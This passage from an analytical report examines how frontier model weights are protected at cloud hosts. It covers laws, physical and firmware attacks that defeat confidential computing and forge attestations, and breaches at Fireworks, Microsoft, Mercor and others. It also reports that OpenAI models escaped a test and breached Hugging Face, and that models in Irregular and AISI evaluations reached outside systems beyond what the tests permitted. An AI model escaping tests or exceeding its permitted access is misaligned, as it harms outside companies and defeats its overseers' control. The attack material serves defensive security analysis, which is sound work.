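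A frontier developer has more money to bargain with than that bank, but it also competes with its host. Google has good reason to keep Anthropic's staff away from the machines that run Gemini. The two companies could instead agree on an independent inspection firm that reports only whether the host met the contract. The developer would need to choose or at least approve the inspectors, since a firm that depends on the host for its income has a reason to be lenient.

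If inspectors get into the building, they could compare the machines' serial numbers with the developer's list, check whether doors and cameras work, and interview technicians without a manager present. They could also check that two people are present when someone opens a server. These checks are worthwhile against theft by a technician, who is unlikely to be able to stage the whole building for an inspection.

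Cameras and entry logs are less useful against the host's management, which decides where the cameras point. An inspector could watch a perfectly guarded row of servers while a copy of the weights ran elsewhere. Habryka noted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that even with cameras and entry logs, Anthropic would have little ability to confirm that they were accurate. A developer can compare the door log with the footage, but they are not independent evidence if the host controls both.

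The developer can collect some evidence itself by putting numbered seals on the machines, keeping an employee at the largest sites, or sending someone through a door unannounced and then checking that the entry appears in the log. If the entry is missing, the log is unreliable, but if it is there, the developer knows only that the host recorded an ordinary visit. These measures would not make theft by management impossible, but a manager would need more accomplices, any of whom might reveal it. Hardware attestation would add evidence not written by the host's staff.

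Outsiders can check even less, and Habryka accepted that publishing the details could help attackers. A customer or regulator who wants to know whether a host protects Claude's weights therefore relies on Anthropic, which relies partly on the host. An independent inspector could reduce this reliance by reporting in confidence to both the developer and the regulator.

Assumptions 1 and 5 hold up much better for evaluators and data contractors who work on the developer's own systems, because the developer sets the rules and keeps the logs. Both assumptions fail where it matters most for hosts, because a host has its own security policy and produces the records an auditor would use to check it.

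### What the law requires, and of whom

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by "internal or external parties", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). "Unreleased" presumably includes the weights of a model like Claude, which the public can use but not download. The wording also covers a host's engineer, whether or not they count as an insider.

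But SB 53 places this duty on the developer, and doesn't impose one on a company merely for hosting somebody else's weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft may have duties as developers, but only for their own models. A developer has to follow the framework it publishes, so a promise about hosts would have legal force, though a regulator could enforce little if the promise were vague.

SB 53 also does little to establish whether the promises are true. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them, as Mayer Brown (2025) noted, but the law does not require the developer to commission such assessments. Legislators had planned to require independent audits from 2030 but dropped the requirement in response to opposition, according to a California State Assembly (2025) committee analysis. The law's whistleblower protections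 are for employees of frontier developers, so they would not cover a host's technician who saw a manager alter a log.

The reporting rule has a larger gap. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, counts as such an incident if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered a theft before anyone was hurt would apparently not have to report it under that part of the definition. A warning would be most useful at that point, both to likely targets such as hospitals and to developers that use the same host.

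New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also applies to large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) and requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The shorter deadline helps only if the host promptly tells the developer about an incident, so developers subject to the Act have good reason to demand immediate notice in their hosting contracts.

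Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any American state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Because the audit is of the developer and not its host, an auditor can ask for the hosting contract and the host's SOC reports, but will probably need the host's consent or a right the developer has already negotiated to inspect the host's data centre. Developers renewing long hosting contracts before 2028 would be wise to include a right of inspection.

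The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to the host's building. Its safety and security chapter, published in 2025, applies to developers that sign it and whose models pose systemic risk. They commit to several measures for weights they haven't released:

- a register of every device and location that stores a copy
- encryption in storage and in transit, and confidential computing where appropriate
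- background checks on employees and contractors who could gain access to the weights
- restricted entry to data centres, with regular inspections for unauthorised people or devices

A developer that rents its machines can hardly meet the last of these without its host's cooperation. The code also treats theft of weights as a serious incident even if no one has been hurt, and gives signatories five days from discovery to report it. Signatories can replace the listed security measures with others that achieve the same aims. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all signed, but as model developers, so their signatures don't commit them to protecting Claude on Anthropic's behalf.

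Legislators can regulate hosts directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, requires their contracts for critical services to include rights to inspect and audit the supplier. It also lets European supervisors directly inspect the most important technology suppliers, and in November 2025 they named the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft among those suppliers. The supervisors check whether banks can keep operating safely, not whether anyone has copied a model, but they can already enter data centres belonging to the three companies that host Claude. A similar law for model weights would give a developer's inspectors the official backing that the German bank relied on.

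## Whether hardware protection holds against the owner of the data centre

A developer would need to inspect a host's building less often if the hardware kept the weights secret whatever happened in the building. In the exchange over Anthropic's policy, defenders of the cloud companies argued that a well-built cloud denies access even to staff standing beside the machine, and cited Amazon's Nitro system. Habryka's side argued that current hardware cannot protect secrets from people who can open it and work on it for as long as they like.

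Both claims could be true, because the first is mainly about logging in to a machine and the second is about attaching equipment to its circuit board. A dishonest technician may be able to do only one of these, but a host's management could arrange both.

### What NCC Group reviewed

Amazon hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, in late 2022 to review Nitro's design. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of the resulting report, assessed seven claims:

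- Amazon's employees cannot log in to the machine that runs a customer's virtual machine.
- The commands they use to administer it cannot read customers' content.
- They cannot read content on the machine's own disks or on encrypted storage volumes.
- They cannot read encrypted data as it crosses the network.
- Every administrative command requires proof of identity and permission.
- Every such command leaves a log entry.
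- The machines run only tested and signed software, which no employee can install directly.

Redford and Kuan concluded that the design fully supports all seven of AWS's claims. AWS publicised their finding of "no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise" those claims.

The reviewers based this conclusion on interviews with senior Nitro engineers, internal documents and screen sharing. They did no hands-on testing and did not examine in depth how Amazon had built particular components. They also wrote that they could not vouch for the accuracy of what Amazon told them, or confirm that the working system matched the design.

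Redford and Kuan's review did not cover attackers with physical access, whom they either left to a separate study or ruled out of scope. They also excluded the building, its physical security, the Nitro cards, and the hypervisor and firmware. None of the seven claims concerns someone who attaches equipment to a running server's memory. The review is good evidence that an Amazon administrator cannot log in and copy the weights, but it does not show that someone with physical access to the server cannot extract them. Amazon's later machine-checked proof does not show this either, because it assumes that the hardware works correctly.

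Redford and Kuan thought that no operator, developer or other employee could slip unauthorised functions into Nitro's software. That is different from Amazon's management deciding to change software that Amazon itself signs. They also argued that employees have no reason to want access to customers' data and that such access would conflict with Amazon's business goals. This argument is convincing for a bank's records but less so for Claude's weights, because Amazon develops competing models.

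### Three physical attacks on protected memory

In autumn 2025, two groups of university researchers published three attacks on the protected memory of server processors. All three use a small device fitted between the processor and its memory. They defeat Intel's versions of confidential computing, SGX and TDX, and AMD's version, SEV-SNP.

The first, Battering RAM, came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. KU Leuven said an attacker could reach the motherboard through data centre maintenance staff, for example, and that the attack leaves no trace. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue then published WireTap, which uses second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reported that within 45 minutes WireTap extracted a machine's attestation key, which signs the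 reports developers rely on.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on newer servers by much of the same team. They extracted the attestation key from an Intel machine with a fully up-to-date security status and used it to sign reports for software running with no protection. They also extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors.

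| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection defeated | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory |
| Equipment cost | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Access needed | Brief physical access to the motherboard | Physical access to the server | Physical access and control of the operating system |
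| What it exposed | Contents of protected memory | Attestation key | Attestation key and other secret keys |
| Chip makers' response | Both called it out of scope; AMD planned no fix | Intel called it out of scope | Both called it out of scope; AMD planned no fix |

The prices exclude the server and the researchers' expertise, but they are still well below the roughly $170,000 that Chuang and colleagues say earlier work gave for such equipment. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says TEE.fail takes three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives about 15. Either would fit within an ordinary repair visit.

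Intel and AMD have consistently said that physical attacks fall outside what their chips protect against. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change the company's earlier position on such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out a fix for the same reason, as does AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* for Battering RAM. After Battering RAM, Intel pointed customers to a further encryption feature on some of its processors and urged them to protect their machines physically, according to SecurityWeek. AMD has occasionally fixed flaws outside its stated limits. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for a different flaw that required physical access.

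The underlying weakness will probably last until the chip makers redesign their processors. When a server processor encrypts the same data at the same memory address, the encrypted result is always the same. An older Intel design for desktop computers avoided this, but Intel dropped it when it raised the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the encryption on current processors with an update. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix in 2026.

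A developer buys confidential computing to avoid having to trust the host, but Intel and AMD expect the host to guard the machine. Chuang and colleagues conclude that users "must ensure they trust their cloud". Designers of systems for AI models also rely on the host. The C8s design assumes the host will not attack the hardware, and *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting facts about large models, excludes tapping the memory and swapping the accelerators from the attacks it covers.

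However, TEE.fail did not attack a guarded cloud data centre. One of its targets was BuilderNet, a system used by the Ethereum blockchain. Flashbots, which helps run BuilderNet, replied that the researchers had attacked a non-production copy in a laboratory, and that it lets operators run the real system only in vetted clouds. That defence is reasonable for Flashbots, whose main worry is an unknown operator with a server at home, but it does not help a developer who is worried about the cloud company itself.

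### Attacks that need only the host's software

Researchers in 2026 found that a host may not need to open the server to get past its protection. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, an attack through the firmware that starts the machine. It lets a malicious host read a protected virtual machine's memory and forge attestations. AMD cannot dismiss this attack as it did the physical ones, because its own threat model treats that firmware as untrusted, since cloud providers control it.

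*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Anyone with that secret could presumably sign a false report that the machine had the latest firmware.

These attacks are harder to detect than the physical ones, because no camera or second technician would see anything unusual. But they are easier to remedy, since a chip maker can often fix a software flaw on machines already in use. A developer should refuse keys to any processor model with a known flaw until the chip maker has fixed it, and should stop using a processor model if its root secret is exposed.

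### Whether the attacks reach the accelerators

Frontier models run mostly on accelerators, and none of the three physical attacks reads an accelerator's memory. The attacks use devices placed between a processor and its removable memory modules. The largest accelerators have their memory sealed in the same package as the chip, so tapping it would take different and probably much more expensive equipment.

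It is less clear whether an attacker who reached that memory could read the weights. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, agree with Yin and Wang that Nvidia's hardware controls who may read the memory but does not encrypt its contents. If they are right, an attacker who got around that control would find the weights unencrypted.

A host has an easier route through the main processor. When a server runs accelerators in confidential mode, the attestation for the whole machine depends on the processor, as Asad and colleagues explain. Chuang and colleagues used their stolen Intel key, together with an Nvidia attestation borrowed from another computer, to pass the checks while running programs on an unprotected accelerator. They tested ordinary applications, including a front end for a language model, but did not test a developer's service for releasing keys to weights. A service that accepted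 the same evidence would send the decryption key to an unprotected machine. The host already stores the encrypted files, so it could then decrypt the weights. Their size would not protect them, because the host has to steal only a key of a few dozen bytes.

The forged attestation report could come from any vulnerable server, whether or not it runs Claude. Chuang and colleagues therefore suggest accepting reports only from specific processors in places known to be secure. Sakurai's TEE Anchor is one way to do this. The organisation that manages a machine signs a certificate for its processor's unique number, and the developer checks that number against the one in the report. The check takes about five milliseconds. It stops a thief who steals a key from a server at home, because the chip maker ties each key to the processor it came from.

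The certificate does not protect against the organisation that signed it. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers with physical access to that organisation's machines and makes the organisation responsible for keeping them out. If Amazon signs, the developer learns that the machine belongs to Amazon, the company whose access the developer was trying to limit. Sakurai describes similar schemes from AMD, which can tie an attestation report to a registered cloud provider, and Intel, which lets the owner of a machine vouch for it.

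The idea could be more useful to a developer if it signed the certificates itself, and only for processors its own staff had seen installed in a locked room. Sakurai also describes the Proof of Cloud Alliance, in which several independent organisations keep a shared register of processors and their locations. Its safeguards include visits by members and tamper-evident radio tags, and a majority must approve each addition. Sakurai criticises the scheme as costly, but the cost would be small compared with a frontier developer's cloud bill, and the evidence would not come from the host alone.

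Results on Intel and AMD processors also don't carry over directly to Nitro, because Nitro relies on Amazon's own hardware for isolation and attestation. A thief could not use a stolen Intel key to forge a Nitro attestation report, but this doesn't show that Nitro could withstand a physical attack designed for it.

### Scrambling the weights in an accelerator's memory

CloakLM is a partial remedy that needs no new hardware. Serving software normally loads a model's layers in order and puts the weights in large continuous blocks, so someone who copies the raw memory can work out which numbers belong together. CloakLM loads the layers in random order, scatters the weights across the accelerator's memory and periodically moves them. It also fills idle capacity on the link to the processor with meaningless traffic, which slows anyone copying data through it.

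Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM by copying an accelerator's memory and trying to rebuild the model from it. They assumed the attacker had the model's architecture and a correct sample answer. Against ordinary software, they rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours. With CloakLM, they could not rebuild even 64-megabyte models in that time. But they only tried different orders of the pieces until the model gave the right answer. A better-resourced attacker might look for statistical patterns that show which pieces fit together. They also simulated an attack on the link instead of building the equipment for it.

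CloakLM had no measurable effect on speed between reshuffles, and each reshuffle took 1.6 to 3 seconds. Jain and colleagues call the slowdown negligible if the software reshuffles once every 1,000 steps, but that depends on how long a step takes. At 30 milliseconds a step, 1,000 steps take 30 seconds, and stopping the model for the whole reshuffle would reduce its output by 5% to 10%. A developer could reshuffle less often, but an attacker would then have longer to study each arrangement. The tests used accelerators with 46 gigabytes of memory and models of up to 30 billion parameters, so the slowdown for a frontier model could differ.

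The greater limitation is that Jain and colleagues assume the operating system, hypervisor and drivers on the serving machine can be trusted. They defend against other customers' machines and people who tap the hardware, but do not try to defend against anyone who can look up where the software has put each piece. A host that controls the hypervisor may be able to do that. CloakLM could still be useful alongside confidential computing, which is meant to keep the host's software out, because it would make a physical copy of the accelerator's memory harder to use. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft harder rather than impossible.

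### One dishonest technician or the whole company

Defenders of the hosts also argued that hardware need not be unbreakable, because guards, cameras and staff rules can make up for its weaknesses. This answers the threat of one dishonest technician well. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* says that Amazon strictly controls physical access at the perimeter and building entrances. A technician who got inside with a TEE.fail device would still need control of the operating system. If staff cannot log in to the machine, gaining that control would normally require an accomplice or a separate software flaw.

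A rule that two people must be present whenever someone opens a server forces the thief to deceive or bribe a colleague. Cameras above the racks make the host more likely to identify the thief afterwards, though that doesn't bring the weights back. Someone watching the footage live may also be able to stop the theft.

The developer may be able to detect someone fitting a device inside a server, because this normally requires switching the server off. When the server restarts, it has to request the decryption key from the developer's key service again. The developer could treat every unexpected restart as a possible intrusion and withhold the key until an inspector had looked inside the machine. Breakdowns are frequent in a large data centre, so this would be expensive across a hundred sites but manageable at three. The inspector would also have to check each machine when it was first installed,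 in case somebody had fitted a device before it arrived.

Tamper response erases the keys when someone opens the case. Until a secure weight module exists, a sensor on a server or locked rack could trigger the erasure, provided that a technician could not disable the sensor unnoticed.

Most of these measures fail if the hosting company itself is the attacker, because its managers control the cameras and records, choose both members of the two-person team and can turn off a sensor that reports only to them. They can also buy an identical server and practise the attack in private. Amazon's classified clouds suggest that it knows how to protect machines against its own staff, but it also offers Claude in ordinary commercial regions.

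Physical safeguards work better against a host's management when the host does not control them. A developer could run the key service and have the sensors and cameras send their data directly to its own security team. A host might reasonably refuse this throughout its data centres but accept it for one locked room.

On the published evidence, a well-run host can probably stop a technician acting alone from stealing model weights, but Intel's and AMD's current processors cannot be relied on to stop the company that owns the hardware. Nobody outside the companies that make them knows whether AWS's Nitro or the largest accelerators would do better.

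### A test with a fake model

An independent team could answer much of this question by trying to steal a dummy model. The developer would fill files with random numbers, encrypt them and load them through its real key service onto the same kind of rack that serves its customers. The rack would need the same protections as one holding real weights, because stealing files from an unprotected machine would prove little about whether those protections work.

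The team should make two attempts. In the first, its members would have a technician's access: short visits, no administrative rights, and the usual cameras and colleagues present. In the second, they would have the access and resources of a host's management, including several weeks with the open machine, spare servers to practise on, and control of the host's firmware and software signing. An attempt would succeed if the team obtained the decryption key, or enough of the random numbers to show that it could copy the rest, before the developer noticed.

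If the second attempt succeeded on a budget that a large company could easily afford, no developer could reasonably rely on that hardware to stop a host's espionage team. A failed attempt would be weaker evidence that the hardware is secure, because a better team might succeed. The testers should therefore publish the time and money they spent, and repeat the test when the hardware changes. A developer could buy most of the equipment needed to test Intel, AMD and Nvidia machines without involving a host. Testing Nitro would require Amazon's permission but might not require a visit to its data centres, because Amazon also installs Nitro-based machines on customers' premises.

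## What breaches through suppliers and contractors show

Past breaches are the best evidence of how partners lose secrets, at least until an independent team tries to steal a dummy model from a working data centre. A frontier developer has a few very large hosts with full copies of its weights, and many smaller partners with accounts, test access or business data. It needs to know whether thieves are more likely to get in through the hosts or the smaller partners, and what they could reach from each.

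### How often a breach involves a supplier

Verizon analysed 12,195 breaches for its *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report*, counting only incidents in which data was confirmed to have reached an unauthorised party. A third party was involved in 30% of them, about twice the previous year's share. Verizon defines involvement broadly, including thefts from a supplier's own systems, intrusions through a supplier's account and attacks on flaws in software that a supplier had sold.

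SecurityScorecard's *2025 Global Third-Party Breach Report* examined 1,000 breaches from 2024 and put the share involving third parties at 35.5%, up from 29%. It likewise counted flaws in suppliers' products. SecurityScorecard sells ratings of suppliers' security, so it benefits when customers worry about suppliers, but its figure is close to Verizon's.

These percentages are shares of breaches, so they don't give the chance that any one supplier will be breached. A single supplier with many customers can also account for many of the breaches counted. In 2024, thieves used stolen passwords to enter about 165 organisations' accounts at Snowflake, a cloud data company, without breaking into Snowflake itself. Most breaches involve ordinary business records, so the figures are weak evidence about a host that guards a few very valuable files. About two-thirds of the breaches involved no third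 party, so a developer that dropped every partner would still face most of the usual attacks.

### Whether anyone has stolen a frontier model

The International AI Safety Report, an evidence review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. A year later, this still appears to be true of the leading closed models. But the first intrusion to reach a customer's private weights at a host happened at Fireworks AI in October 2026.

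The lack of public cases is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose thieves took a leading model's weights once a year on average, and the public learned of one theft in five. The chance of three years passing without a public case would still be 55%. The share of thefts that become public could be even lower, since a spy agency would want to keep its copy secret and the developer may never detect the theft.

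### Two breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks runs open models, whose weights anyone can download, for more than 10,000 customers. It also lets customers train their own versions. It is much smaller than the cloud businesses of Amazon or Google, though investors valued it at $17.5 billion in July 2026.

On 6 October Fireworks found an intruder using its internal credentials. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the intruder had reached settings for evaluation jobs, where customers had stored keys and tokens for other services. Fireworks at first reported no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or traffic. On 9 November, after investigating with the security company Palo Alto Networks, it reported that the intruder had reached secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights in a limited set of accounts. A customer whose weights were reached would have wrongly believed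 them secure for a month if it had trusted the first statement.

How much the intruder gained depends on what "incomplete" means. If some of the files were missing, the intruder might be unable to run the model. But a version saved partway through training may work nearly as well as the finished one. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese news report, translates the word as "unfinished", which fits the second meaning but may only reflect the translation. None of the public accounts identifies whose weights were taken. Since Fireworks mainly serves open models, the weights were probably adapted versions of those models, in which case the intruder gained a customer's improvements and not a secret frontier model.

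The second breach started at one of Fireworks' suppliers, a cloud company that hosted its research machines. On 24 October an intruder reached the machines through that company and ran an unauthorised program on them. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. A customer's contract with Fireworks could have protected the customer only if it included a flow-down clause covering the cloud company or a rule keeping customers' files off research machines.

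Fireworks blamed the first breach on criminals who steal access to AI models and resell it, a practice called "LLMjacking". Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, had seen individual victims incur more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, with some reaching $1 million in total. A criminal can sell a stolen login immediately, but weights are useful only to a buyer with enough chips to run them. The group may therefore have come across the weights while looking for something easier to sell, whereas a state's hackers would search for weights first.

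The damage also spread to what customers had entrusted to Fireworks. David recounts that an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence data in a cloud environment Uber had built for Fireworks, without triggering Uber's alerts. At Cursor, a maker of coding software, a key issued to Fireworks gave access to a store of records from coding agents. Passwords in those records led to a tampered extension, which Cursor's marketplace served for about 11 hours. David cautions that no public statement confirms that these incidents came from a single intrusion.

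Some customers heard about the breaches quickly. Uber received notice on 9 October and cut its data connections the same day. Notion, which makes workplace software, heard from Fireworks only on 2 November, nine days after the second breach. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted its data at Fireworks the day after. On 6 November it learned that customers' data might be involved after all. The exposure affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces and included chat transcripts. Even with such a fast response, nine days without a warning would be far too long for weights that a thief can copy in minutes.

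Hugging Face, the largest library of open models, was breached in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. The intruders were OpenAI models that had escaped from one of OpenAI's tests. On the way, they used a machine at the cloud company Modal. Modal's technology chief said in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that a customer had left the machine open to anyone on the internet. As with Snowflake, a customer made the mistake and the cloud company's own platform apparently was not breached.

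### Cathedral and Anthropic's business software

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The agents exploited weaknesses in software that Anthropic gets from other companies, according to Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026). *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the systems reached included sales, personnel and IT, and that Anthropic confirmed limited access.

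The agents reached salary records, internal messages and some customers' contact and account details. Anthropic said they did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. According to Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

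This is modest evidence that Anthropic keeps its weights well apart from its office software. The evidence would be stronger if Cathedral had spent weeks trying to get from the office software to the weights. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic closed the access that day. A hostile intruder might have been harder to detect, and could have used the messages to learn which engineers can approve a new copy of the weights.

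### One testing firm, four developers

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests how well models can hack, usually inside simulated networks with no connection to the internet. In 2026 a configuration error left internet access open, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached real companies' systems during the tests.

Neither Irregular nor its customers noticed for months. Anthropic found three cases on 24 July by searching its transcripts, and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI two days later (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic then found a fourth case, involving the same partner and the same kind of error. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) dates that case to January. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the firm corrected the problem the same day, and mentioned time pressure as a factor.

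The developers' announcements made one supplier's failure look like several unrelated ones. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular told all the affected developers in late July, but that they disclosed their incidents one at a time over seven weeks. Google was the last to disclose, in September, and its tests had taken place in May. Because they shared a supplier, four careful customers had the same gap in their testing at once, which is an example of correlated risk.

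Outside experts dispute Irregular's description of the failure. Irregular argued that the cases came from a single evaluation scenario and were "not materially separate incidents", and it gave no total. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objected that incidents can share a cause and still be separate. Woodward has the better argument, because a developer needs the number of failures to know how often a supplier fails, and cannot work that out from words like "several" and "a handful".

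No weights appear to have leaked. Irregular reported no evidence that anyone had breached its customers' systems, and Anthropic said that its tests ran on dedicated machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems. The companies harmed were outside ones. Two of the three companies in Anthropic's July cases had not detected anything until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

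The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests frontier models, had a comparable problem that month. It had deliberately allowed the models internet access, but some went beyond what the tests permitted. According to OpenAI, the institute's monitoring detected the activity three days after the tests began, and staff contained it within about an hour of detection. The institute also published the number of events and when it detected them. So evaluators with similar access can differ widely in how closely they monitor its use, and a developer can ask for evidence of that monitoring before granting access.

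### Access through contractors

In April 2026, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the group had got beyond the contractor's environment. Stolen access like this can do real harm, especially when the model is good at hacking, but the developer can revoke the access.

A few weeks earlier Mercor, which hires experts to write and grade training data for AI developers, had confirmed a breach and traced it to malicious code in LiteLLM, free software that passes requests to different AI models. Hackers claimed to have taken a large amount of Mercor's data, and Meta paused its work with the company. A data contractor doesn't hold model weights, but its files can reveal how a developer trains its models and which problems the developer is working on. The route also matters because Mercor's customers had probably never considered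 LiteLLM one of their suppliers.

### How a state got into Microsoft's cloud

Each of these firms is much smaller than the companies that host Claude and ChatGPT. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) covers the best-documented failure at a large host. The board was a group of government officials and private security experts who investigated major incidents.

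In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people. They took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department. They didn't need to steal customers' passwords because they could forge logins with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts and should have retired years before. A second flaw made Microsoft's systems accept that key for company and government accounts.

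The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion, using an alert it had written itself and detailed logs it paid extra for. When the board reported, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It also criticised Microsoft for letting a compromised laptop from a newly acquired company connect to its corporate network in 2021. A smaller firm's weakness may therefore matter even at a host with thousands of security engineers.

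Microsoft has since made detailed logs available to more customers at no extra charge and moved its signing keys into tamper-resistant hardware that replaces them automatically. It later moved the service that signs consumer logins into confidential virtual machines, the same kind of protection that developers want for weights. But in July 2025 the researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found another flaw in Microsoft's login system, which could have let an attacker pose as an administrator at almost any customer. Microsoft fixed it within days and found no sign that anyone had used it. The US government dismissed the review board's members in January 2025, so no standing body now exists to investigate such failures in public.

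Nobody has reported that the 2023 hackers reached an AI model. A forged login could still threaten weights if it let an intruder act as the developer's own cloud administrator. The best defence in that case is a key-management service outside the host's login system. Honest guards and technicians at the host would do little to stop this kind of attack.

Staff at a large host can also steal. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. Prosecutors alleged that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if Ding was working there when he was in China. Ding took Google's own secrets, not a customer's, but the case shows that one employee of a major host could copy valuable AI files for months, and that an entry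 log can be wrong without any executive being involved.

### Large hosts or smaller firms

The cases differ more in what the intruders reached than in how they got in.

| Case | Way in | Weights | Use of a model | Business data or secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | Forged logins | None reported | None reported | Email from 22 organisations |
| Mercor, 2026 | Malicious code in free software | None reported | None reported | Contractor's data |
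| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Contractor's access | None reported | Yes | None reported |
| Irregular, 2026 | Configuration error in tests | None reported | Models ran as intended, but with internet access | Outside companies' data |
| Cathedral, 2026 | Weaknesses in business software | No, according to Anthropic | None reported | Salaries, messages and customer contacts |
| Fireworks, 2026 | Internal credentials, then a cloud supplier | Incomplete weights of some customers | Customers' keys exposed | Billing records, datasets and secrets |

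Smaller firms account for most of the listed breaches, but there are also many more of them. Nobody knows how many firms with similar access had no breach, or how many of those were never attacked. A host with no known breaches may have excellent defences or may not yet have been targeted by a capable thief. None of the cases involves theft by a technician who opened a server, perhaps because such thefts are rare or hard to notice.

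A developer can consider the chance of a breach separately from the chance that a breach leads to the weights. As an invented example, suppose it has forty smaller partners, each with a 5% chance of a breach in a given year. It should expect two such breaches a year, and has an 87% chance of at least one. Suppose it also has three large hosts, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing the weights. The smaller partners are then the greater danger to the weights only if more than about one in 67 of their breaches lets an attacker copy them. With smaller partners, the developer should therefore focus on cutting the paths from their accounts to the weights, even if it cannot stop the breaches themselves. This doesn't work for large hosts, because they already hold the files.

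That division works only while smaller firms hold no copies of the weights. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, argue that specialist AI clouds and companies that run models for others have become targets, partly because of Anthropic's efforts to stop rivals from training on Claude's answers. They list Lightning AI and Fireworks among the autumn's breaches. Frontier developers are short of chips, and Anthropic's August risk report warned of new compute at providers whose security varies in maturity. A developer that puts a full copy with a smaller firm could lose the whole model, as it could with a large host, and the smaller firms have a record of breaches. It would do better to give such a firm only a less capable model until the firm has passed the same inspections and withstood the same attempted thefts as the large hosts.
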